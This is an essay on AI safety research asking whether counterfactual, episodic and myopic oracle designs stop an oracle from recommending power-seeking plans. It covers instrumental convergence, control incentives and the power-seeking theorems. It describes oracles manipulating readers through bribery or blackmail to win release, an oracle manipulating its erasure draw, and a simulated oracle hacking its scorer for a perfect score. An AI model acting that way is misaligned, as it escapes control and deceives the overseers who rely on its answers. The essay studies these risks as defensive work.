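# Whether counterfactual and myopic oracle designs remove instrumentally convergent recommendations

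## Two ways an oracle's advice can come to favour gaining power

An oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. It cannot move money, send messages or run machinery, so it affects the world only through people who read its answers and act on them. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that a superintelligent system, one well beyond human ability, could direct the future according to flawed goals. A general solution to that problem had proved harder to find than expected, so they examined oracles.

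Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, count it as a safety advantage that question-answering systems neither directly affect the world nor plan for the long term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also saw a strategic advantage. He wrote in the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI* that a wise asker could use an oracle's answers to make later steps safer, while an unwise asker without an oracle would presumably build a world-transforming AI directly. More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that estimates how probable a statement is and has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

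People can ask an oracle for a forecast, such as a share's price next week, or for a plan, which sets out steps towards a goal for a reader who may carry them out. To write a good plan, the oracle has to compare possible courses of action and predict where each one leads, so it does the planning even though it doesn't act on the plan itself. Heitzig (2026) remarks in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer. This is especially true of plans, because a plan is of no use unless someone follows it.

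### The instrumental convergence thesis

Some steps help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2007) used this observation in *The Basic AI Drives* to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The standard example, from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play any more games once someone switches it off, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own measure, and a capable enough robot will act to prevent it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) restates the argument and adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

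Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its usual wording and its name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It states that certain intermediate achievements raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumentally convergent steps. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People file their tax returns without any such urge, because filing averts trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

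The two lists of convergent steps match closely, though the pairing in the fourth row is loose.

| Omohundro | Bostrom | Why the step helps |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation | A system that still exists can go on working for its goal |
| Protecting the utility function (the system's numerical ranking of outcomes) | Goal-content integrity | A system whose goal has changed will work for something else |
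| Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning produces better decisions |
| Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection | The same inputs yield more of what the goal calls for |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition | Space, time, matter and energy serve nearly every project |

Omohundro also expects systems to model their own workings, spell out their goals and behave like the rational agents of economic theory. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most items on both lists are forms of power. Philosophers dispute how far the thesis holds. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supports only some of the predicted tendencies, while Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis for power.

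Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. He adds that an agent without easy ways to gather resources, or with rivals of similar strength, may find that gathering more is not worth the effort, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. We should therefore not expect a plan for a small, near-term goal, such as a dinner next Tuesday, to begin with raising money.

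The instrumental convergence thesis combines a claim about means with a prediction about agents. The claim is that certain steps make many different goals easier to reach, which is true or false whoever holds the goal. The prediction is that agents will pursue those steps, and it applies only to an agent with a goal of its own. Building an oracle without such a goal therefore undercuts the prediction but doesn't affect the claim about means. Bostrom says that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. That goal could be one that a user includes in a question to the oracle.

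### Steps that serve the oracle's own score

An oracle can give power-seeking advice because the advice benefits the oracle. Training scores the system's answers with a numerical reward and shapes the system to earn more of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how this creates a risk, since an oracle's answers inform users' decisions, and an oracle with goals about the world could pursue those goals indirectly through users' actions.

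In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) illustrate the danger with a simple model. A person has asked a question, and the oracle must choose one output from a list. Most outputs end the session with an ordinary reward. One output, labelled *e*, eventually leads people to release the oracle from confinement, which brings the highest reward available, so an oracle that maximises reward chooses *e*. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one such output exists. The forms they suggest *e* might take include feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail and answers that subtly change the world until the oracle is released. If the person asked for a plan, *e* could be a sensible-looking programme of work whose fourth step is to connect the oracle to the company's servers so that it can monitor progress.

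Release is only one thing an oracle could gain through its answers. In an example from Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, a system predicts that a share will be worth nothing in a week. Traders trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt, and the system receives full reward for accuracy. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. An answer of 0.1 would keep investors away and make 0.1 correct, while an answer of 0.9 would attract money and effort and make 0.9 correct. Since either answer would be accurate once people heard it, accuracy can't determine which one the oracle gives, and a capable system could learn to choose answers that make the world easier to predict. A more predictable world benefits an oracle that will face more questions later.

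All these cases share one causal structure, which takes three nodes to draw:

answer → world → reward

The answer changes something in the world, and that change alters the reward. A system has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing. The name comes from *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a refined definition under the longer name "instrumental control incentive". Write D for the answer, X for some part of the world and U for the reward. Suppose the oracle gives its usual answer, but X takes the value it would have had under a different answer *d*. Write U(X_d) for the reward in that mixed case. A control incentive over X exists if, under every optimal way of answering, some *d* makes

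E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where E is the expected value given what the system has observed. The share prediction shows how the test works. Keep the answer "worthless", but let the share have the price it would have had after an unremarkable forecast. The answer is now wrong and the reward drops, so the oracle had been earning its reward through its effect on the price.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram permits a control incentive over X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the answer through X to the reward. Such a chain does not guarantee that the incentive exists. The theorem covers a single decision by a system that answers optimally, does not measure how strong an incentive is, and depends on the arrows being drawn correctly. Within those limits, designers can remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers by breaking the chain that runs through them.

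### Steps that serve the question

Suppose a designer has removed the oracle's incentive to seek power for itself. A charity asks it for a plan to bring a new vaccine to every child in a poor region within twenty years. A competent answer might include an endowment so that the programme could survive losing a donor, long contracts that bind the only two manufacturers, a seat on the committee that sets health policy, and a charter that later trustees cannot easily rewrite. These steps involve resource acquisition, self-preservation and goal-content integrity, but they give power to the charity. The plan would still include them if the oracle were to shut down permanently right after printing it, because they help with what the charity asked.

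Most people would call that plan prudent, and nothing in it is sinister. Such plans become more worrying as the goal gets harder and the planner more skilled. The same reasoning that favoured securing supply and getting a seat on the committee then favours cornering a market and controlling the committee.

The definition of a control incentive deliberately excludes such cases. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may push X in a particular direction, yet there is no incentive to control X if it has no path to the reward. They discuss a system that recommends posts to a user. If the system is rewarded for clicks, it can gain by shifting the user's opinions, for instance with posts that stir strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. Their remedy is to reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the original, uninfluenced user, so that shifting the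 user's opinions does not increase the reward. The user still reads the posts, however, and may still be influenced by them. Similarly, an oracle's plan can still affect the world because the reader can carry it out.

Bengio and colleagues limit their own proposal in much the same way. No part of their training procedure rewards the predictor for the consequences of releasing its predictions, and they prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their guarantee covers misalignment that arises within the predictor, but not misuse by people who put an honest predictor to harmful ends, or the safety of agents that others build on top of it. Their design does include a guardrail, which estimates the harm that would follow from releasing an answer and can withhold it, but this check is separate from the predictor's lack of a stake in the outcome.

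Indifference also has a drawback, because an oracle with no stake in outcomes has no reason to warn anyone about them. In his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers and cares about them as the asker does, so that it would give a warning. If the vaccine plan would ruin a neighbouring country's supply, an indifferent oracle will mention this only if the question asks about side effects or the scoring method rewards mentioning them.

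It may not be possible to tell from a plan's wording which cause produced it. An oracle might recommend "Buy more computing power and run the oracle on it day and night" because this would lead to an easier or larger reward, or because it is sound advice for a charity with a hard logistics problem. Removing the control incentive eliminates only the first reason.

### The horizon of the reward and the horizon of the question

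The difference also shows up in time horizons. The reward's horizon is how far ahead events can still affect the oracle's own score. The question's horizon is how far ahead the plan's goal lies. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the two differ greatly. A user asks for the best way to solve climate change, with a healthy climate in 100 years as the goal. In principle, the designers could follow the advice for a century and then give the reward. That would be too slow for training, and bad advice would do great damage in the meantime, so in practice someone has to score the answer long before the result is known. The oracle may then receive its reward within minutes for a plan that covers a hundred years.

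The reverse combination is also possible. An oracle whose reward accumulates over years of service might be asked about tomorrow's weather. The question leaves no room for an ambitious plan, but the oracle could still increase its reward by slanting its answer so that people come to rely on it.

Bostrom's condition on self-preservation shows why the distinction matters. If an oracle's score is final when the session ends, the score gives it no reason to keep itself running afterwards. But the hundred-year climate plan still needs an institution that survives for a hundred years, keeps its mandate through changes of government and funds itself. Those requirements come from the question, so ending the oracle's reward earlier doesn't change them.

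Counterfactual oracles, episodic rewards and myopic training all change how an oracle is rewarded. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only in occasional erasure events, when its answer is hidden from people, so nothing a reader does can raise its score. Episodic rewards count only what happens within one bounded session. Myopic training gives each action credit only for its immediate reward. These designs shorten the reward's horizon or separate the reward from the reader's actions, but they don't shorten the horizon of the question, which the reader sets. An oracle asked how to reach a distant and difficult goal may therefore still advise gathering money, control or influence, if those steps are the best answer to the question.

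## Why the best plan for a question may begin with acquiring resources

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which computes a route, shows it to the driver and leaves the driving to them. He called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, classes the proposal as an oracle that makes plans, and quotes the short program in which Karnofsky tried to spell it out. In words, the program does this:

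1. It turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. It predicts the outcome of each possible course of action.
3. It scores those outcomes and keeps the action with the highest score.
4. It reports that action to the user, with the predicted consequences.

An agent working on the same request could run the same first three steps as the oracle and differ only in the fourth, where it would act instead of reporting. If the agent's best first move is to gather money or influence, step 3 will put that move at the top of the oracle's report, even though the oracle has no reward of its own and no stake in what the user does next.

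A scoring rule can also cause harm by itself, even when the system gains nothing from the harm. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example adapted from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers confidently that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer perfectly satisfies the literal request, because the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing.

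### Ranking every plan that might cure cancer

Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* retells, in partly fictional form, a conversation with AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines ranking all possible plans for curing cancer by how likely each is to work. He argues that most of the plans that might work involve both acquiring resources and "consequentialism", which here means choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to.

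He adds that most of these plans acquire resources in ways hostile to human values, because a process that pursues a goal efficiently can be specified with little information, while specifying what people care about takes a great deal. Few of the plans that gather resources will therefore respect human values unless something selects for those that do.

So far Wentworth has only listed plans, and no agent has chosen or done anything. Suppose someone builds an honest, interpretable oracle and asks it for a plan from the list. Wentworth argues that the space of plans is exponentially large, that most plans fail, and that most of those that succeed seek power in unfriendly ways. He thinks many people instead imagine that if they requested 100 plans, perhaps half would be reasonable. In his view, the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and people mistakenly look for it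 in the AI that decides. Readers could inspect each plan before using it, but both speakers doubt that readers would recognise the bad ones.

Wentworth's two claims don't have equal support. The first applies the instrumental convergence thesis's claim about means to a hard goal. The second is about most plans, but when plans are ranked by chance of success, only the top ones matter. If a harmless plan came first, the hostile plans below it would do no harm, however many there were. We therefore need a reason to expect hostile plans near the top, and simple mathematics provides part of one. A planner that may ignore other people's interests can use every plan open to a considerate planner, plus others. Its best plan is therefore at least as likely to work, and may be much more likely to work where other people stand in the way.

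Yudkowsky defended a similar view in 2021 in written exchanges with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. Ngo asked about a system that writes plans for people to read but never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select the plans. He argued that if a superintelligent system designs a tiny machine, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. He compared the planner to a mindless time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. Some of its outputs would stop people from interfering, because interference means fewer paperclips.

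Ngo then described a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this could be noticeably less dangerous, but added that anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical. Its plans would then be as dangerous as an agent's, without any other internal change. A user who asks an oracle for help with their own circumstances is giving it the real world in this way.

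Rob Bensinger stated the argument most explicitly in 2023. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans weighted more heavily. If we know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, such as a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain, he holds that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He allows that some successful plans are safe but thinks the vast majority are not.

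### Plans that tell the reader to run another planner

A plan written in advance must also allow for results that nobody knows yet. If a five-year research programme has a review every month, and each review has two possible outcomes, a plan with instructions for every case would need 2^60 branches, or about a billion billion.

One commenter on Raemon's dialogue concluded that an oracle facing a large and chaotic problem has four possible outputs. It can report that it found no plan, report that it ran out of time or memory, recommend that the reader run a reasoning system that responds to events as they happen, or request a constant stream of observations and return one small step at a time. The first two don't help the reader. The safety of the third depends on the system the reader runs, and in the fourth case the oracle itself acts as such a system.

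Human plans often take the third form. For example, "Hire good scientists and let them follow the results" relies on a reasoning system made of people. The problem arises when the work is too hard or too fast for people, so the best plan calls for an AI and the computers to run it. A designer may limit the oracle's reward to a single session, but that limit doesn't apply to the second AI, which might run for years and earn reward throughout.

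The commenter conceded that a cure for cancer might not need any of this, since rapid trial and error on a huge scale could be enough. Other commenters thought that short rules could replace much of the branching. For example, a chess coach cannot list every move in advance but can write down principles that improve a pupil's play. They disagreed about whether even a perfect book would let a beginner beat the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, and nobody in the discussion could say how much of a messy real-world task such rules would cover.

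### An invented example: getting a drug approved

The following case and its numbers are made up. The head of a small company asks an oracle which plan gives the best chance of getting a drug approved within five years. The oracle compares three plans. Under plan A, the company runs its trials on its current budget. Under plan B, it first raises money and buys the only supplier of a key ingredient. Plan C adds a campaign to weaken the regulator by lobbying and hiring away its best reviewers.

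| Plan | Chance that the trials finish in time | Chance of approval if they do | Chance of approval within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present budget | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B: raise money, buy the supplier | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C: plan B, and weaken the regulator | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rounded. The oracle returns the plan *p* that maximises

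P(approval within five years | the company follows *p*),

and the maximum is 0.65, so it recommends C.

Suppose also that the oracle's reward is final before anyone reads the answer. The oracle then has no control incentive over the supplier, the regulator or the company. It recommends C because C has the highest number in the column the question is about.

The two middle columns show how the plan gets from fundraising to weakening a public body. Under plan A, the most likely failure is that the trials don't finish, and money and a secure supply remove most of that risk. Once plan B has raised the chance of finishing to 0.92, even a perfect supply chain could raise the total to at most 0.60, so any large further gain has to come from the regulator's decision. A planner that keeps removing the biggest remaining obstacle will eventually find that the obstacle is people doing their jobs, such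 as the regulator's staff.

Suppose the head of the company instead asks how to enrol the first patient within a month. Raising money and buying a supplier take longer than that, and they occupy the few staff who would otherwise recruit patients. The chances of success might be 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.35 for C. In that case, changing only the question's time horizon leads the same oracle to recommend A.

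The calculation leaves out patients whom a weakened regulator would fail to protect, because the question didn't mention them. If the question had excluded plans that interfere with the regulator, the oracle would have recommended B, whose chance of success is 0.10 lower. B still begins with acquiring resources, though most people would regard it as ordinary business.

### Counting goals

A mathematical result bears on how often the best plan takes this form. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that certain symmetries in a Markov decision process are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state, choosing an action in each and collecting rewards that depend on the states it visits. A policy is a rule for choosing those actions. An action "tends to" be optimal when it is optimal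 for most reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses the same definition.

In a small example, one action leads to a single end state and another leads to a choice among three. The rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The second action leads to three of the four, so it is best with probability 3/4.

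The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, each giving a different reward function. The highest reward falls on the lone end state in 6 of them and on one of the other three in 18, which is again 3/4. Mathematicians call such a set of rearrangements an orbit, and "most" in the theorem means at least half of every orbit.

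The word "power" has an exact meaning as well. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the definition for a state *s*:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\* is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which is excluded because power concerns the future. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is thus the agent's average ability to earn future reward, before its reward function is known. Under this definition, a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions.

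Permanent shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, which is to remain shut down. Turner and colleagues had shown that avoiding shutdown in a small example environment gives the best average reward for at least half of reward functions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise the figure to at least three-quarters, and they suggest that in Pac-Man perhaps one reward function in a million makes immediate death the best choice. They also extend the theory from optimal policies to decision-makers whose choices change when someone changes a goal parameter.

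A planning oracle closely fits that description, with the question as the parameter. The mathematics maps a scoring rule to the best action, whether the rule belongs to the system or to a person typing a request. The theorem can therefore apply to an oracle that has no goals of its own, provided that the oracle returns the best plan.

But with an oracle, we count the questions people ask instead of reward functions, and people don't spread their questions evenly over all possible outcomes. In the small case, suppose people ask only how to reach one of the four end states. If they ask about all four equally often, three in four answers begin with the second action. If 70 percent of their questions are about the lone end state, only 30 percent of answers begin that way. An office that asks its oracle for seating plans and travel routes could go years without being advised to acquire resources.

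### What selects the plan

Alex Turner, the theorem's lead author, rejects the claim that danger lies in the space of plans itself. He separates two ideas that often share a name. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, while what he calls success-conditioned convergence is the claim that most plans that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous. Wentworth and Bensinger argue for the second.

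Turner objects that both need an assumption about how the AI arrives at a plan. He imagines standing in a hallway between a room of apples and a room of bananas, each with a one-way door. The layout prevents him from having both fruits, but it doesn't determine which room he enters. Similarly, the world determines which plans would work, but something else determines which of them the AI picks. Bensinger's random draw, weighted by length, already assumes a way of picking, and there is no particular reason to think a real AI would pick that way.

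The invented drug company shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a planner drafts plans like C as often as plans like A, and that they succeed as often as the table indicates. Among the drafts that succeed, the share resembling C is

0.65 / (0.65 + 0.30) ≈ 68 percent.

If the planner drafts plans like A a hundred times as often, perhaps because it learned from the records of ordinary drug companies, the share falls to 0.65 / (0.65 + 30), or about 2 percent. The world is the same, and each plan works as well as before.

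Turner measures the difficulty by what he calls the alignment tax, the chance of success that a planner gives up by restricting itself to safe plans. If no safe plan can reach the goal, the danger comes from the task. If safe plans are plentiful and work well, any danger comes from the planner. Most cases fall in between, and there the planner's way of choosing determines whether it accepts a lower chance of success to stay safe. Turner doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe. He leaves open a weaker conjecture, that training a system hard for success tends to produce one that picks dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

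Turner's objection seems logically right, and Yudkowsky had already made a similar point. Karnofsky's program checks every possible action, which no real system could do. Yudkowsky noted in his reply that any actual answer depends on both the scoring rule and what the search method generates easily. But the objection is no reassurance about Karnofsky's program as written, because step 3 selects the plan with the highest score whatever else that plan involves. For the drug question, it always returns C. An oracle that drafts the kind of plan a sensible consultant would write, and stops when one looks good enough, might return A or B. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of these two kinds of system training produces.

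### Where on the scale the argument starts to hold

Ngo tested the argument in Raemon's dialogue by applying the same wording to a series of tasks: winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem, and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, and Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem and probably for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy, but asked what about curing cancer would make the argument hold there too.

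Commenters offered several answers. One suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a large company is hard and involves other people at every step. Ngo found this reasonable but incomplete, and asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

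Another reply argued that chess programs are harmless because they search only among legal moves, but that an oracle asked for the plan most likely to win could recommend something harmful even in chess. In one commenter's story, to guard against a blunder by its reader, the oracle tells them to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the reader knows about an affair and loses on purpose. The oracle gives this advice because it has more actions to choose from and keeps looking for extra certainty after finding a good plan, not because the game has become harder.

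A third answer is that the best plan depends on how the task compares with what the reader already has. If the reader has ample resources and a clear route to the goal, a planner will recommend carrying out the task directly. In the drug example, plan B beats plan A mostly because the company is short of money. A large manufacturer with its own factories might find that plan A gives it a 0.55 chance of success from the start, so it would have little reason to buy another company.

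Ngo accepted that a strongly goal-directed system would do most of these tasks better, but denied that a system has to be strongly goal-directed to do them very well. Evolution selected humans strongly for pursuing goals in the world and hardly at all for doing science, so he expects AI could surpass people at science while remaining comparatively poor at conquest. Yudkowsky thinks the two abilities are much more closely linked. Neither can say where on Ngo's list the change occurs, and the plan-space argument doesn't supply a threshold either. It gives more reason for concern as tasks get harder, messier and more contested, and very little for the everyday questions an oracle would mostly receive.

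### Doubts about useful means

Three philosophers examine whether an action's usefulness implies that a rational planner would take it. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his own ends, but that he is unlikely to pursue it because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to acquire. An agent has to weigh the time and other resources a means would use, the risk of failure and the alternatives. If its only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. The same reasoning applies to the one-month version of the drug question.

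Gallow also asks what we could predict about an agent whose desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires as they are, and towards choices that offer more choices later. He finds no general lean towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources. Plans B and C leave less to chance, so the first tendency fits the drug example.

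Gallow's would-be billionaire turns down the money because his goals include other things he wants to do with his life. A question seldom includes everything the person asking it values. The head of the drug company may care about patients, the law and evenings at home, but the request mentioned only approval within five years. An oracle that takes the request literally considers only costs that lower the chance of approval, so it will recommend means that the person who asked would never have chosen on their own.

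Thorstad makes a related distinction between degrees of power-seeking. Most people pursue some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control over the whole world. Arguments for AI catastrophe require AI systems to pursue power to that last degree, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that they would. Plans B and C also differ in degree, as do C and any plan that would threaten a whole society.

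He also objects to counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent can move around forever but never leave. By the logic of the theorem, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. Either this is an easy technical fix for shutdown avoidance, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown under another description, in which case counting states was a poor guide from the beginning. The small case has the same weakness. Describing its lone end state as nine slightly different ones changes nothing in the world, but it lowers the chance that the second action is best from 3/4 to 3/12.

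Thorstad's third objection is that we can infer little about an agent with its actual values from the fact that most rearrangements of those values would favour avoiding shutdown. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the opposite preference. Researchers studying oracles could avoid this problem by collecting people's actual questions and using those, rather than arbitrary rearrangements, to estimate how often the best answer involves acquiring resources.

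Thorstad offers an exchange with GPT-4o as evidence that language models do not take goals so literally. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research, it refused and explained why. The exchange is evidence against the idea that a language model would choose plans for speed alone, and it fits Turner's point that how plans are chosen matters. It is weaker evidence about hard goals, because the plan-space argument concerns plans that would succeed, and GPT-4o's list would not cure cancer.

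Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He represents a position by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position offers all of another's lotteries and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

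In many real choices, which position is better depends on the agent's goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. Another lets it give any one outcome probability 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 1 and 0 expects 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that values them at 1, 0 and 0 expects 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices without some knowledge of the agent's goals.

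An oracle has that knowledge because the question states the goal. The gap in the ranking therefore limits what an outsider can predict about the oracle's advice in general, but the oracle can still work out that raising money comes first for this company and this drug.

Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which makes almost any outcome achievable. When an agent has many strong rivals, pursuing power is risky and rules out other things worth having, such as a quiet life. An oracle's reader can be in either situation. A small drug company that tried to dominate its industry would probably fail, so the plan most likely to get its drug approved won't include trying. A government with no serious rival could ask the same question about a national programme and receive a plan to take control of the whole industry, because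 the government might succeed.

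## How the erasure event removes the motive to influence readers

The best answer to a question can include power-seeking steps even when the oracle gains nothing from them. The counterfactual oracle addresses a different problem, that an oracle can raise its own score by influencing its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a cruder design that always shuts the oracle down before anyone sees the answer. Such an oracle can't raise its score through either manipulation or accuracy, so training gives it no reason to be useful. Their solution is to score a small random share of the answers and show people only the rest.

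### From question to reward

A session with a counterfactual oracle runs as follows:

1. A person asks about some quantity F that somebody can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, a number *o*.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event happens. Its probability, ε, is small.
4. If there is no erasure event, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then does the reader see the answer.
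5. If there is an erasure event, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic scorer stores it, waits for the real value of F, takes that value from a source the designers chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle for how close it came.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simple model, the output *e* leads people to release the oracle. Here, *e* earns the oracle nothing. If people read *e*, the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero. If they don't, nobody releases the oracle, and the scorer treats *e* as a bad forecast.

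The reward is

R = I · S(F, *o*),

where I equals 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper, in the sense used here, if its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Squared error with a minus sign, −(F − *o*)², is a common example. Suppose a share will be worth 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4, so that its expected value is 40. Under squared error the best answer is 40. Under plain absolute error, −|F − *o*|, the best answer is 0, so that rule isn't proper in this sense.

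Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* yields a proper scoring rule:

S(F, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (F − *o*) · *g*′(*o*).

To see why, let *m* be the expected value of F. The expected score is then *g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*) · *g*′(*o*), which is the height at *m* of the tangent line to *g* at *o*. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so the line is highest at *m* when it touches the curve there, which means *o* = *m*. Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives the squared-error rule plus the term F², which the oracle can't affect in an erasure event.

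The best answer now follows in two steps. Answers that people read contribute nothing to the reward, so

E[R | *o*] = ε · E[S(F, *o*) | erasure, *o*].

The factor ε shrinks the expected reward of every answer in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. In an erasure event nobody reads *o*, so *o* can't change what happens to F:

E[F | erasure, *o*] = E[F | erasure], for every *o*.

The proof depends on this second equation, which gives F a fixed expected value. A proper scoring rule then makes *o* = E[F | erasure] the best answer. If the equation did not hold, the oracle could raise its score by pushing F towards a value that is easier to predict.

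The proof also requires ε to be the same for every answer. Under the squared-error rule, all scores are zero or negative, so an imperfect oracle does better in a session without an erasure event, where it scores zero. An oracle that could influence the random draw would therefore have a reason to make erasure less likely.

F must also be something people can specify fully and measure, because the scorer has to find it out after an erasure event. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody also tests the treatment in the erased sessions. This condition is awkward to meet when the answer is a plan, because nobody in those sessions has read it.

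Within these limits, one erasure event can cover many questions, with the scores added together. A person can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely. The oracle names an outcome and gives its probability, and the scorer uses a rule built from an increasing function *g*. Naming an outcome of probability *p* and reporting *p* correctly earns *g*(*p*) on average. With *g*(*o*) = *o*² and outcomes of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three choices earn an average of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome.

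### What the trained oracle predicts

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the prediction, company number *i* earns 26 − *i*, so profits run from 25 down to 0. When people do see it, investors and consumers react, and the profit becomes

0.7 × (undisturbed profit) + 0.6 × (prediction).

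The network learned only from erasure events. For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the correct counterfactual prediction is 6. Once people read that prediction, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A prediction that remains true after publication must satisfy *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 10.5.

The network's error went to zero in the erased sessions but not in the others, where the remaining error can be calculated from the formula. A company with undisturbed profit *u* earns 1.3*u* after a published prediction of *u*, so the squared error is 0.09*u*². The average over the 26 companies is about 19.

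Heitzig regards this gap as a basic flaw, because people who ask a question know they will read the answer, and a forecast for a world without readers describes the wrong world. In a worked version of the start-up example, the founder's chance of success is 0.4 when she gets no informative answer. If the oracle announces 0.4, her chance drops to about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 lowers it to about 0.23, and repeating the process brings it down towards 0.1. Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a rule that leaves the oracle no discretion. The flaw matters a great deal for a share price that traders set after reading the forecast, but not for the date of an eclipse.

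The company experiment provides little evidence about manipulation because each company has only one self-consistent prediction and no output gives the oracle another way to earn reward. Armstrong later ran a simulation that included such an output. Predictions ranged from −5 to 5, and the outcome depended on the published prediction. Predictions in a tiny region around 2.5 represented hacking the set-up and earned a perfect score. An oracle scored on its published predictions tried 101 values, found 2.5 and gave that answer from then on.

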